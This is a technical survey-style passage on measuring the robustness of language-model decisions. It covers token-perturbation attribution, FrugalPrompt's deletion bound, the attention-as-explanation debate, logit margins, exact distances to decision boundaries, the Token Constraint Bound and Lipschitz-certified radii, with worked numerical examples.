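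Suppose the original margin is 4.0, and changing three tokens separately gives margins of 3.9, 0.2 and 5.5. The second change removes 95% of the margin, and the third increases it, which means the original token had been lowering the margin. A test that counted only flipped decisions would rate all three tokens as equally unimportant, because none of the changes flips the decision.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies a similar idea to model errors, tracing the preference for one output token over a specific alternative back to the input. In one instruction-following task, the word "comma" in the prompt should have counted against the model's choice. It did in Qwen3-4B but not in the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which got the task wrong. Other errors were not visible in the input scores, so flat scores don't prove that the input was irrelevant.

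For an answer of several tokens, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, keep the original answer fixed and measure how much its log-probability falls after each change. Freshly generated answers are harder to compare, because a different token early on can change everything after it. If the model's developer doesn't expose probabilities, the assessor has to sample many answers and compare their distributions, as in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025).

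Tokens can also be perturbed in groups. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does this for models that take both images and text. It ranks the tokens by an importance score, divides them into at most 20 groups and perturbs the groups cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked. This takes at most 21 runs, however long the prompt is. If the ranking is good, the probability of the original answer drops sharply after the first few groups.

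### What each kind of change confuses

| Test | What stays the same | What can look like importance |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The remaining tokens | Shorter text, shifted positions, broken grammar |
| Neutral replacement | Length and positions | The filler's own effect, unnatural text |
| Plausible replacement | Length, positions, natural wording | New information in the replacement |
| Gradient | The whole input | A steep slope that soon levels off |

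Deleting a token moves every later token one position earlier and leaves fewer tokens to share the attention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid the shift by masking the token in every layer and head, so the other tokens keep their positions. The gap may still affect the model's output, though, since ordinary text has no gaps.

Deleting tokens can also remove the task. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, give an example with a system instruction, three context passages and a question. Removing each part in turn gave the question 92% of the credit, one passage 8% and the rest none. Without the question, the model had nothing to answer, whatever evidence the passages contained. It makes more sense to compare tokens with the same role, such as the words of the passages.

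Neutral replacement keeps the length constant, but a neutral token is hard to find. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) inserted a long string of slashes before mathematics questions, and the average score of each of the six models they tested went up. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 72.3% to 74.6% on one benchmark. Several of the other gains were under one percentage point, but the meaningless filler still changed some answers.

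A control group helps separate the effect of the token from the effect of the edit. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) replaced all the prepositions within a certain distance of a target word with newlines, and compared the damage with that from replacing the same number of random content words. In OPT-1.3B, replacing the prepositions lowered the target word's probability by 0.088 on average and did more damage than the control at 16 of 21 distances. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it lowered the probability by 0.012 and never did more damage than the control, so that drop is not evidence that prepositions matter especially. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that newlines have a structural meaning, and that average effects differed by up to a factor of two between repeated runs.

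Replacing a token with a plausible alternative produces text that could have appeared in the model's training data. ReAgent, one of the methods compared in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), repeatedly swaps each token for likely alternatives and measures the change in the answer's log-probability. The result depends on the replacement. In a film review, changing "excellent" to "good" hardly moves the margin, while changing it to "terrible" may reverse it. An average over such swaps therefore combines the effect of removing the old word with the effect of adding the new one. This is often the relevant quantity for robustness, since real perturbations also replace the token, but it doesn't measure how much the original word contributed.

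Gradient scores don't require any edits. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the margin with respect to every embedding at once, and for a small movement $\delta$ of one embedding $e$,

$$m(e + \delta) \approx m(e) + \nabla_e m^\top \delta.$$

Swapping one word for another is rarely a small change. The slope can also be close to zero because other evidence already determines the answer, even if the token would be decisive without that evidence.

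*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* warns that deletion scores depend on how the tokens are removed, so scores can be compared fairly only when the perturbations are identical. The highest-ranked tokens are worth testing in two ways, such as deletion and replacement. If deleting a token has an effect but no replacement does, the cause is more likely to be shifted positions or broken grammar than the token's meaning.

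### Two tokens that back each other up

Take the review "A dull tedious film with a famous cast" and a classifier that labels it negative. These are made-up margins of "negative" over "positive":

| Input | Margin | Margin lost | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words present | 3.0 | – | negative |
| "dull" removed | 2.6 | 0.4 | negative |
| "tedious" removed | 2.5 | 0.5 | negative |
| Both removed | −1.0 | 4.0 | positive |

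Removing both words lowers the margin by 4.0, but the drops from removing each word alone add up to only 0.9, too little to change the label. The extra 3.1 is the interaction between the words, which arises because when only one is removed, the other still supports the label. Testing one word at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters much.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case in which every member of a team of AI agents has an identical clone. Removing any one agent then changes nothing, so leave-one-out testing gives none of them credit. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging a member's effect over every order of removal. Removing "dull" causes a drop of 0.4 if it goes first and 3.5 if it goes second, an average of 1.95. The average for "tedious" is 2.05,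 so together they account for the full drop of 4.0. These averages don't show that removing only one of the words has little effect, so an assessor also needs the separate and joint results.

Sengupta and colleagues take the opposite approach with a score called RISE, which credits a passage only with information that the rest of the prompt doesn't contain. They prove that exact duplicates all score zero. This prevents repetition from inflating a passage's importance, but in robustness testing RISE, like leave-one-out, can miss repeated text that matters. An instruction that appears twice would score zero both times, even if the answer depended on it entirely.

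There are usually too many combinations to test one by one, so an assessor can remove random groups instead. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove each token or passage with probability one half, so any given pair is missing from a quarter of the runs, or about 8 in 32. They then fit a linear model that predicts the effect of a removal from which items are missing. For the film review, a least-squares fit to the four margins gives the two words weights of 1.95 and 2.05. Both words therefore matter, but the model predicts a loss of 1.95 from removing "dull" alone, when the real loss is 0.4. A large gap between the fitted weight and the single-token result is a sign of redundancy. Since about half the prompt is missing in each of these runs, the assessor should confirm a suspected pair by removing only those two tokens from the intact prompt.

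### The deletion bound in FrugalPrompt

Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, turn this reasoning into a bound. Their aim is to save money by deleting unimportant tokens from prompts. Let $f(D)$ be the increase in the model's loss when the set of tokens $D$ is deleted. Write $c_i(A)$ for the extra loss from deleting token $i$ when a set $A$ is already gone. The interaction of $i$ and $j$ is the amount by which the absence of $j$ raises that cost:

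$$c_i(A \cup \{j\}) - c_i(A).$$

If we define the loss in the film example as the lost margin, deleting "dull" increases the loss by 3.5 when "tedious" is already gone and by 0.4 when it isn't, so the interaction is 3.1, as before.

The bound rests on two assumptions. Deleting token $i$ alone costs at most $C s_i$, where $s_i$ is its importance score and $C$ is a constant for the task. And no interaction exceeds another constant, $\gamma$, whichever tokens are already missing. Then for any set $D$ of $q$ tokens,

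$$f(D) \le C \sum_{i \in D} s_i + \frac{\gamma}{2}\, q(q-1).$$

The bound follows from deleting the tokens one by one. Each deletion adds at most the loss it would cause alone, plus $\gamma$ for every token already deleted. This extra term is 0 for the first deletion, $\gamma$ for the second and $2\gamma$ for the third, so over $q$ deletions the extra terms sum to $\gamma(0 + 1 + \dots + (q-1)) = \gamma q(q-1)/2$. For the two words in the review, the bound gives $0.9 + 3.1 = 4.0$, which equals the true loss. With 20 deletions and the same $\gamma$, the interaction term alone is 589, far too large to be useful.

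Redundant tokens interact positively, as in the review, not negatively as Raiyan and colleagues expect. Negative interactions arise when both tokens are necessary. If a prompt contains a door code in two halves, removing either half ruins the answer, and removing the other half as well does no further damage. Raiyan and colleagues are right to treat negative interactions as harmless, and the theorem is unaffected because $\gamma$ limits the positive interactions.

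The phrase "whichever tokens are already missing" also matters, because testing every pair of tokens in the full prompt can miss interactions. If the prompt contains three copies of a fact, deleting any two may do no harm, so every pair has an interaction of zero. Two copies interact only once the third is gone.

The bound is not a certificate for a real model. The importance scores come from a BERT model with 110 million parameters, while the prompts go to much larger models such as Llama-3 70B. Raiyan and colleagues don't check that the scores apply to the larger models or estimate $C$ and $\gamma$, so they describe the guarantee as conditional.

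### How accuracy falls as tokens are dropped

Their experiments measure the damage directly. They kept the highest-scoring 80%, 60% or 50% of the tokens, in the original order, and used greedy decoding. These are the results for Llama-3 70B with GlobEnc, a scoring method that combines attention with the lengths of vectors:

| Tokens kept | Sentiment accuracy | Summary word overlap (ROUGE-1) | Commonsense question accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
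|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.3% | 0.235 | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 94.8% | 0.235 | 86.2% | 66.9% |
| 60% | 94.3% | 0.231 | 83.8% | 36.2% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 0.228 | 81.6% | 23.1% |

Deleting half the tokens lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points on sentiment but by 68.8 points on mathematics. Raiyan and colleagues attribute the larger drop to interactions between deletions, which can grow with the square of the number of deletions under their bound. That explanation doesn't fit the results very well, because doubling the deletions from 20% to 40% increased the drop in mathematics accuracy from 25.0 to 55.7 points, a factor of 2.2, whereas quadratic growth would give a factor of 4. A simpler explanation is that many individual tokens in a mathematics problem are indispensable, since losing one number is enough to make the problem unsolvable.

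The choice of tokens also makes a large difference. LLMLingua-2, a rival compression method, kept 86.0% accuracy in mathematics with 80% of the tokens, against 66.9% for GlobEnc. GlobEnc did better on sentiment with half the tokens, at 93.8% against 64.4%. Neither result alone shows how much deletion a task can tolerate.

As a control, Raiyan and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% of the tokens, supposedly the most important. OpenAI's o3-mini still classified 91.4% of the reviews correctly but solved only 4.0% of the mathematics problems. The reviews may contain many words that indicate the same label, or the model may have seen the test reviews in training. Raiyan and colleagues favour the second explanation but concede that their experiments can't rule out others.

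Here too, methods with similar accuracy can make different decisions. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (Song, Ham and colleagues, 2026) compared two rules for choosing 64 of an image's 576 tokens, one based on attention and one on diversity. The tokens chosen by both rules made up only 18% to 26% of those chosen by either, yet accuracy was close on most of the four benchmarks. On one benchmark, variants of the paper's own method that used only diversity or only attention scored 58.7% and 56.0%, but exactly one of the two was right on 13.4% of the questions.

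### Keeping the attention and losing the answer

Sparse decoding saves computation by letting each new token attend to only a small part of the preceding text, which also makes it a large-scale test of removing tokens. The omitted-mass identity implies that dropping tokens with little total attention weight should barely change a head's output, so a method that keeps nearly all the weight looks safe.

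Ruiz Williams (2026), in *Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding*, tested a token selector on Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model. The selector kept 97 positions: the first token, the latest 64, and two earlier blocks of 16 whose average keys best matched the current query. On a text of 2,042 tokens, these positions held 92.30% of the attention in layer 12. The best possible choice of blocks would have held 92.52%. Most of this attention was easy to capture, since the first token and the latest 64 alone held 79.59%.

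In a separate test, Ruiz Williams hid a fact in a long text and checked whether the first token of the model's answer was right. It was right on 27 of 45 prompts with full attention and on 8 with only the 97 selected positions. In another comparison, full attention got 17 of 30 right, the query-based selector got 9, and a selector that kept the tokens with the most accumulated attention got none. Past attention does not reliably identify a fact that no earlier token needed.

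The third experiment compared whole continuations. Ruiz Williams took 15 text openings and gave the selector four budgets, from 97 to 769 positions, for 60 runs. In comparisons over 128 tokens, every run diverged from the full-attention text within 43 decisions. Some changes were mild, though. With 769 positions and a context of about 2,000 tokens, the median perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model, differed by only 0.3% on the full-attention continuation.

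The attention, retrieval and continuation results come from different test set-ups, so they don't show that the missing 7.7% of attention caused any particular error. They do show that answers need checking even when a high share of attention is retained. The paper corrects an earlier version, which described this kind of sparse attention as lossless.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

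Researchers had already argued over whether attention weights explain a model's decisions, mostly for recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often didn't correlate with gradient scores and correlated only weakly with leave-one-out tests, although these two measures agreed well with each other. They also found very different sets of attention weights that led to practically the same prediction. They argued that if several sets of weights fit a decision equally well, none can faithfully explain it.

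Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the argument based on alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A decision can also have more than one valid explanation. On some datasets, attention was hardly needed. For news articles, making all the weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

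Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave various attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the model reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights trained to differ from the originals. The original weights thus contained information about which words mattered. But on one of the four datasets, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

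The part that both sides accepted matters more for robustness testing, because an assessor would like attention weights to predict the results of leave-one-out tests. Redundancy may explain some of the mismatch. If other words supply the same information, removing a word with a large weight can have no effect, and the word's gradient may be small for the same reason. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reports that erasing the largest attention weight left the decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases, even in models that typically weighted ten or fewer sentences.

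Later work on transformers has mostly confirmed that raw attention weights are a weak guide to which tokens matter, but has also found better ways to use them. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) multiplies each attention weight by the relative length of the token's value vector and by how closely that vector's direction matches that of the layer's output. In removal tests on four language models, this score predicted the damage best and raw attention worst. The tests excluded attention sinks, so the ranking applies to ordinary tokens.

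Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the raw attention weights but use removal tests to learn how much to rely on each head. The training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less computation than a single run, and the scores are about as accurate as those from dozens of removals on the same prompt. The learned scores consistently outperform both gradients and a plain average over heads; the plain average worked poorly for one of the models.

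To test causation, Dangal and Shakya raised the attention scores of function words such as "the" and "of". The attention these words received from nearby positions rose by 16% to 24%, but predictions in GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B didn't improve. But they verified the increase only at a distance of five tokens and measured the effect on predictions at 40 to 90 tokens, so the extra attention may not have reached the words that mattered.

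## Computing the margin and the region where the decision holds

Removal tests measure how much each change reduces the winner's lead. An assessor can also compute how large a change can be before the decision flips. For the last step of the network, where a matrix turns the final hidden state into logits, a single run of the model is enough to compute this exactly.

### How far the logits can move

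Let $k$ be the token with the highest logit. The top-two margin is its lead over the runner-up:

$$g = z_k - \max_{j \ne k} z_j.$$

Suppose a perturbation changes each logit $z_j$ by $\varepsilon_j$. If $|\varepsilon_j| < g/2$ for every $j$, greedy decoding still picks $k$. The logit $z_k$ falls by less than $g/2$ and every other logit rises by less than $g/2$, so $z_k$, which started at least $g above the others, remains the largest. This bound can't be loosened, because the top two logits tie if $z_k$ falls by exactly $g/2$ and the runner-up rises by $g/2$.

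This half-margin condition also counts changes that all the logits share, which is unnecessary. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the ranking and the probabilities as they were, but it breaks the condition for any margin up to 10. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove a sharper condition that uses only the spread of the changes, the largest minus the smallest. For any rival $j$,

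$$(z_k + \varepsilon_k) - (z_j + \varepsilon_j) \;\ge\; g - \big(\max_v \varepsilon_v - \min_v \varepsilon_v\big),$$

so the decision holds whenever the spread is below $g$. The half-margin condition follows from this one, since the spread is at most twice the largest change.

Suppose the logits are 5, 4 and −10, so the margin is 1. If they rise by 2.0, 2.3 and 1.8, the half-margin condition fails because every change exceeds 0.5, but the spread of the changes is only 0.5 and the first token keeps its lead. If instead only the third logit rises, by 6, the spread condition fails too, but that token reaches only −4 and the first token still leads. The decision can therefore hold even when both conditions fail. It holds exactly when each rival gains less on the winner than the amount it was behind, and an assessor can check this only with separate limits for each rival.

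These conditions are most useful when an assessor knows a limit on the logit changes but not the changes themselves. Wu and Xu stated them for differences between programs that run the same weights, but their proof applies to any two lists of logits, including those from an original and a changed prompt. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, switching from 32-bit arithmetic to BF16 changed the most affected logit by about 0.26 on average. For a prompt with a change of that size, the half-margin condition guarantees that the decision holds if the margin is above 0.52. The flips they recorded in BF16 clustered at small margins.

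### Margins and probabilities

The softmax makes each probability proportional to $e^{z}$, so the top two probabilities differ by a factor that depends only on the margin:

$$\frac{p_{(1)}}{p_{(2)}} = e^{g}.$$

A margin of 0.1 means the winner is 1.1 times as likely as the runner-up, and a margin of 2.3 makes it about 10 times as likely. If a commercial model returns only the log-probabilities of its top tokens, the margin $g$ at temperature 1 is the difference between the two largest.

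Two decisions can have the same margin even if the winning token's probability is very different. The top two tokens might have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.09, or of 0.10 and 0.01 with the rest spread over many other tokens, and the margin is 2.3 in both cases. By Felicio's result on total variation, a flip in the first case requires moving at least 40.5% of the probability, while moving 4.5% can be enough in the second. The same decisions can therefore rank differently in robustness depending on whether the limit is on logit changes or on probability changes.

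Brett (2026), in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, measured the margin at 256,577 positions of Wikipedia text in Qwen3.5-4B-Base. The median was 1.03, so at half of the positions the most likely token was less than 2.8 times as likely as the runner-up. Thirty percent of the margins were below 0.5 and 5% were below 0.065. Wu and Xu measured the margin only at the first token of the answers to 500 questions and found a median of 2.31, with 10% of the margins below 0.35. The difference may come from the text as much as from the models, since an encyclopedia article often has several plausible next words.

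According to a theorem in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the share of positions with a margin below $t$ should grow in proportion to $t$ when $t$ is small. Brett estimated the constant of proportionality at 0.762. This predicts that 5% of margins lie below 0.065, which matches the measurement, and that 38% lie below 0.5, where the measured share was 30%. The rule is useful for estimating how many decisions a very small disturbance could change, but it is less reliable for larger ones.

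Rounding can distort these measurements. In BF16, two logits between 16 and 32 can differ only by multiples of 0.125. When Brett computed the margins in BF16, the 256,577 positions had only 223 distinct values. Redoing just the last matrix multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic, from the same hidden states, gave 238,399 distinct values. The deployed model's output still depends on the rounded logits, so a recomputed margin of 0.01 describes the geometry but doesn't guarantee that the BF16 model will produce the same result.

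Comparing margins between models is also risky, because doubling every entry of the decoding matrix would double every margin without changing any greedy decision. Brett notes that the margins of Qwen3.5-4B are about twice those of an older 1.3-billion-parameter model and takes this as a sign of better-separated tokens, but a difference in scale could also explain it. To find how far the hidden state is from a flip, an assessor has to convert the margin into a distance.

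### The distance to the nearest boundary

Write $h$ for the vector that enters the decoding matrix and $w_j$ for the row of that matrix belonging to token $j$, so that $z_j = w_j \cdot h$. The winner's lead over rival $j$ is $(w_k - w_j)\cdot h$. If $h$ moves by $\delta$, the lead changes by $(w_k - w_j)\cdot\delta$. A step of a given length reduces it fastest when it points directly against $w_k - w_j$, and then the lead falls by $\|w_k - w_j\|$ per unit of distance. It therefore takes a step of length

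$$d_j = \frac{(w_k - w_j)\cdot h}{\|w_k - w_j\|}$$

to bring rival $j$ level. All the points where $k$ and $j$ tie form a flat boundary, and $d_j$ is the distance from $h$ to it. The smallest $d_j$ over all rivals is the exact radius $r$ within which the greedy choice can't change. (If the model adds a fixed bias $b_j$ to each logit, $b_k - b_j$ joins the numerator.)

The margin is only the smallest numerator, and the nearest boundary may belong to a different token. Consider a model with three tokens and $h = (1, 1)$:

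| Token | $w_j$ | Logit | Behind the winner by | Distance to its boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2.0 | – | – |
| 2 | (1.9, 0) | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

The runner-up's logit is only 0.1 below the winner's, but the two tokens have nearly the same vector. Almost any movement of $h$ raises or lowers both logits together, so closing the gap takes a step of length 1.0. Token 3's logit is 1.0 below the winner's, but a step of length 0.45 is enough to close that gap. This step takes $h$ to $(0.6, 1.2)$, where the logits are 1.2, 1.14 and 1.2.

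Checking only the top two tokens gives a radius of 1.0, which is too large. Dividing the margin by the largest of the lengths $\|w_k - w_j\|$ never overestimates the radius, but here it gives $0.1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.045$, a tenth of the true value. There is little reason to use either shortcut, because computing all the distances takes only one extra pass over the decoding matrix, about as much work as computing the logits a second time.

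Only the smallest $d_j$ is the exact distance to a change in the top token. The boundary between tokens 1 and 2 is 1.0 away, at $(0, 1)$, but token 3 already scores higher than both there. The closest point where token 2 ties for the highest score is the origin, 1.41 away. $d_j$ is therefore only a lower bound on the size of the perturbation needed to force token $j$ as the output.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* describes each token's region as the set of hidden states closer to that token's vector than to any other token's vector. This matches greedy decoding only if all the vectors have the same length. In the example, greedy decoding selects token 1, although $h$ is closer to $w_3$ (distance 1.0) than to $w_1$ (1.41). Brett reports that the lengths in Qwen3.5-4B vary by less than 5%, so the description is more accurate for that model, but the formula for $d_j$ is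 exact whatever the lengths.

The formula measures Euclidean distance. For a perturbation budget in the maximum norm, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w_k - w_j$. This reduces the distance to token 3 to 0.33 and leaves the distance to token 2 at 1.0.

### What the final normalization changes

The radius depends on which side of the final normalization an assessor measures it. The formula above applies to the vector after normalization.

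Llama and Qwen models use a version that divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The division scales all the logits by the same positive factor, so it can't change which one is highest. Boundaries are therefore flat before normalization too, and the distance formula still works if each entry of $w_k - w_j$ is first multiplied by its gain. But the distance to a boundary now grows in proportion to the length of the vector. With all gains equal to 1, the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(10,10)$ normalize to the same point and give the same logits and margin, but the second is ten times as far from the nearest boundary, 4.47 instead of 0.45. A radius measured before normalization is therefore hard to interpret without the length of $h$.

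After normalization, the model can't reach every point. In the example, all normalized vectors lie on a circle of radius $\sqrt2$. The nearest tie, $(0.6, 1.2)$, is 0.447 away but lies slightly inside that circle, so the model can't reach it. The nearest tie on the circle is 0.453 away. The computed radius is still a valid guarantee, but the real distance to a tie can be somewhat larger.

GPT-2 uses layer normalization, which also subtracts the average entry and adds a learned offset. The offset generally bends the boundaries in the space before normalization, so the flat-boundary formula is not exact there.

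### The whole region and the largest ball inside it

The radius describes the largest ball around $h$ in which the decision holds, but the full stability region is usually much bigger. *DeepFool* (2015), an early paper on attacks against image classifiers, shows that for any model whose last step is linear, this region is a convex polyhedron, a body with flat faces, and the smallest change that flips the label leads straight to the closest face.

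In the three-token example, token 1 wins wherever the first coordinate of $h$ is positive and the second is less than twice the first. This region is an unbounded wedge, but the largest ball around $(1,1)$ that fits inside it has a radius of only 0.45. A step from $(1,1)$ to $(3,0)$ is five times as long as that radius, yet it makes the decision more secure because it moves away from both boundaries. Someone who knows only the step's length would have to treat it as dangerous.

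The gap between ball and region grows with the number of dimensions. The hidden state of Qwen3.5-4B has 2,560 entries. Because $\sqrt{2560} \approx 51$, a random step typically moves only about one fiftieth of its length towards or away from any given boundary. To cross that boundary, it would typically have to be about 50 times as long as the shortest route, and half of all random steps lead away from it. With 248,319 rivals, a random step is more likely to head towards at least one of them. Even so, the radius is the right measure for an adversary who can choose the direction, while random noise can usually be far larger without changing the decision.

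Because the decision region is convex, if two final hidden states lead to the same token, so does every point on the straight line between them. If an assessor tests ten versions of a prompt and all of them keep the decision, then every weighted average of their ten final hidden states also keeps it, even if that average lies outside the ball. This doesn't cover an eleventh version whose hidden state isn't one of these averages.

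Stability regions have flat faces only at the end of the network. Earlier layers have them too, but the layers that follow bend their boundaries. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions inside transformers where small changes to the internal vectors hardly affect the output, while at the borders the output changes sharply. These regions became more distinct with training and with model size. They also appeared to be much larger than the polytopes studied in earlier research, which are pieces of the space where a network behaves exactly like a linear function. A method that certifies one polytope at a time could therefore miss most of the stable region.

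Applying the final decoding matrix to an earlier layer can't replace this kind of test. When Brett tried this, the margins at layers 4 to 20 were near zero, and at layers 24 to 28 many positions that the model later predicted correctly still looked undecided. These low values reflect unfinished computation and don't show that the final decision is fragile. The radius at the last hidden state also doesn't limit how far a token's embedding can move without changing the decision, because a change at the input passes through every layer before it reaches that state.

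### The Token Constraint Bound

In *Beyond Confidence*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose another stability measure for the last hidden state, the Token Constraint Bound. It has the form of a radius, but it limits changes in the token probabilities rather than changes in which token ranks first. (These are not the Liu, Zhang and Zhao who work on verification.)

Let $p$ be the list of next-token probabilities, and let $\tau$ be the largest change in $p$ that the assessor will tolerate, measured as a Euclidean length. For a small step $\delta$, the probabilities change by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to $h$. The length of $J\delta$ is at most $\|J\|_F\,\|\delta\|$, where $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Setting this equal to $\tau$ gives the bound:

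$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\tau}{\|J\|_F} = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,\|w_i - \mu\|^2}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_j p_j w_j.$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average of the token vectors, weighted by probability. The bound is large when the likely tokens have similar vectors, or when no token other than the winner has much probability.

Like the exact distance, the measure depends on how close the rivals' vectors are to the winner's, which the probabilities alone don't show. Liu and colleagues moved the vectors of the ten strongest rivals towards the winner's or away from it, while holding the probabilities fixed. For 90% of prompts, the bound rose when the rivals moved closer and fell when they moved away. The exact distance to each of those rivals' boundaries would change in the same direction, since a smaller $\|w_k - w_j\|$ with the same lead means a larger $d_j$.

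But the bound can be much larger than the distance to a flip. In the three-token example, with $\tau = 1$ as in the paper's experiments, the bound is 2.73, six times the true radius of 0.45. At $(0.6, 1.2)$, where tokens 1 and 3 tie and the true radius is 0, the bound is still 1.66. A smaller $\tau$ shrinks every value by the same factor, so the bound stays positive at a tie.

A tolerance of $\tau = 1$ is also very large, since two lists of probabilities can be at most $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ apart. It allows a change from 95% against 5% to 25% against 75%. Liu and colleagues use the bound to compare prompts, and the choice of $\tau$ doesn't affect that comparison, but with a tolerance this large the values can't serve as safe distances.

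The bound also assumes that the derivatives at $h$ stay the same along the whole step. For two tokens whose vectors are a distance of 1 apart, the formulas give:

| Winner's probability | Exact distance to a flip | Token Constraint Bound ($\tau = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 71 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 708 |

When the model is very confident, a small step hardly changes the probabilities, and the bound extrapolates this low sensitivity far beyond the range where it holds. At 99% confidence, a step of about 5.5 towards the rival already changes the probabilities by the full tolerance of 1, whereas the bound gives a step of 71. The exact distance grows in proportion to the margin, while the bound grows exponentially.

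Liu and colleagues measured correlations in Llama-3.1-8B that fit this account. They compared the bound with the margin and with the effective vocabulary size, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which is 1 when one token has all the probability and 100 when 100 tokens share it equally.

| Prompts | Correlation with effective vocabulary size | Correlation with margin |
|---|---|---|
| 309 diverse prompts | 0.95 | −0.40 |
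| 360 confident prompts | 0.08 | 0.62 |

On the diverse prompts, the bound was highest where the output distribution was flattest. If $n$ tokens share the probability almost equally and their vectors are all at a distance $D$ from the average, the bound is $\tau\sqrt{n}/D$. Each probability is too small to change much, so the distribution stays steady, but the top token's lead may be close to zero. A measure of distance to a flip should not rise as the margin falls. The correlation of −0.40 is clearly negative, although the paper's appendix describes it as near zero and explains that margins hardly matter for flat distributions. On the confident prompts, the few remaining competing tokens determine the bound, and their probabilities shrink as the margin grows, which explains the positive correlation of 0.62.

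The bound may still be a useful score for choosing prompts. Liu and colleagues rephrased or reordered the inputs and measured worst-case accuracy. It was 65% for prompts tuned for both accuracy and a high bound, and 40% for prompts tuned to make the right answer more probable. The comparison shows that the combined tuning helped, but not that a high bound means only a large perturbation can change the decision.

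A high bound also doesn't mean the answer is right. In one arithmetic problem about trimming trees, the model always answered correctly and the bound was 8.2. Adding the irrelevant remark that the worker works seven days a week cut accuracy to zero and raised the bound to 47. A different prompt with the same remark produced a wrong answer with a bound of about 49,450. The margin roughly doubled between these two wrong answers, from 5.2 to 11.3, while the bound rose about a thousandfold.

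For a guarantee on the distribution, an assessor can use another result from Wu and Xu, who prove that the total variation is at most $\tanh(s/4)$ at temperature 1, where $s$ is the spread of the logit changes. This holds for changes of any size. If no two token vectors are more than $D$ apart, a step of length $\|\delta\|$ produces a spread of at most $D\|\delta\|$. In the three-token example, $D$ is $\sqrt5$, so a step of 0.1 can move at most 5.6% of the probability.

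### Class labels

Choosing a classifier's label is the same kind of decision as choosing the next token, but with fewer candidates. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token choice as classification with one class per vocabulary entry. The conditions on the logits and the distance formula apply unchanged to classifiers, with $h$ as the vector that enters the last linear layer.

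With only two classes, an input with a smaller margin is always closer to a flip. There is a single boundary, and an input's distance from it is its margin divided by $\|w_1 - w_2\|$, which is the same for every input. If the two class vectors of a sentiment classifier are 2 apart, a review with a margin of 3 is 1.5 from the boundary and a review with a margin of 1 is 0.5 from it. With three or more classes, an input with a smaller margin can be farther from a flip, as the three-token example shows.

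Liang and colleagues argue that comparing the top two candidates is the natural way to describe a boundary between many classes, because a decision changes only where the two highest scores are equal. This is correct at the boundary, but the two leading candidates at a point away from it may not be the two that tie at the boundary. In the example, token 3 starts with the lowest score but is the first to tie with the winner.

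## Guaranteeing how far embeddings can move

Guaranteeing robustness to input changes requires a limit on how much the layers can enlarge a change before it reaches the last hidden state. Lipschitz constants limit how much each layer can enlarge a change, and bound propagation tracks the range of values each layer can produce. Randomized smoothing needs no limits on individual layers because it runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, but its guarantee covers the vote and not the original model.

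### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

Suppose the logits are $L$-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, so that moving the embeddings by $\delta$ moves the list of logits by some $\varepsilon$ with $\|\varepsilon\| \le L\|\delta\|$. The winner's lead over rival $j$ then changes by $\varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_j$. For a given length of $\varepsilon$, this difference is largest when the whole change goes into these two entries in equal and opposite amounts, and then it equals $\sqrt2\,\|\varepsilon\|$. No lead can fall by more than $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$, so the decision holds whenever

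$$\|\delta\| < \frac{g}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a margin of 5 and $L = 10$, the certified radius is 0.35. The half-margin condition gives only $g/(2L) = 0.25$, because it allows for both logits moving by the full length of $\varepsilon$ at the same time, which is impossible.

Doubling the decoding matrix doubles the margin, but it also doubles $L$, so the radius stays the same. The radius is therefore better than the margin for comparing models, as long as their embeddings have similar lengths.

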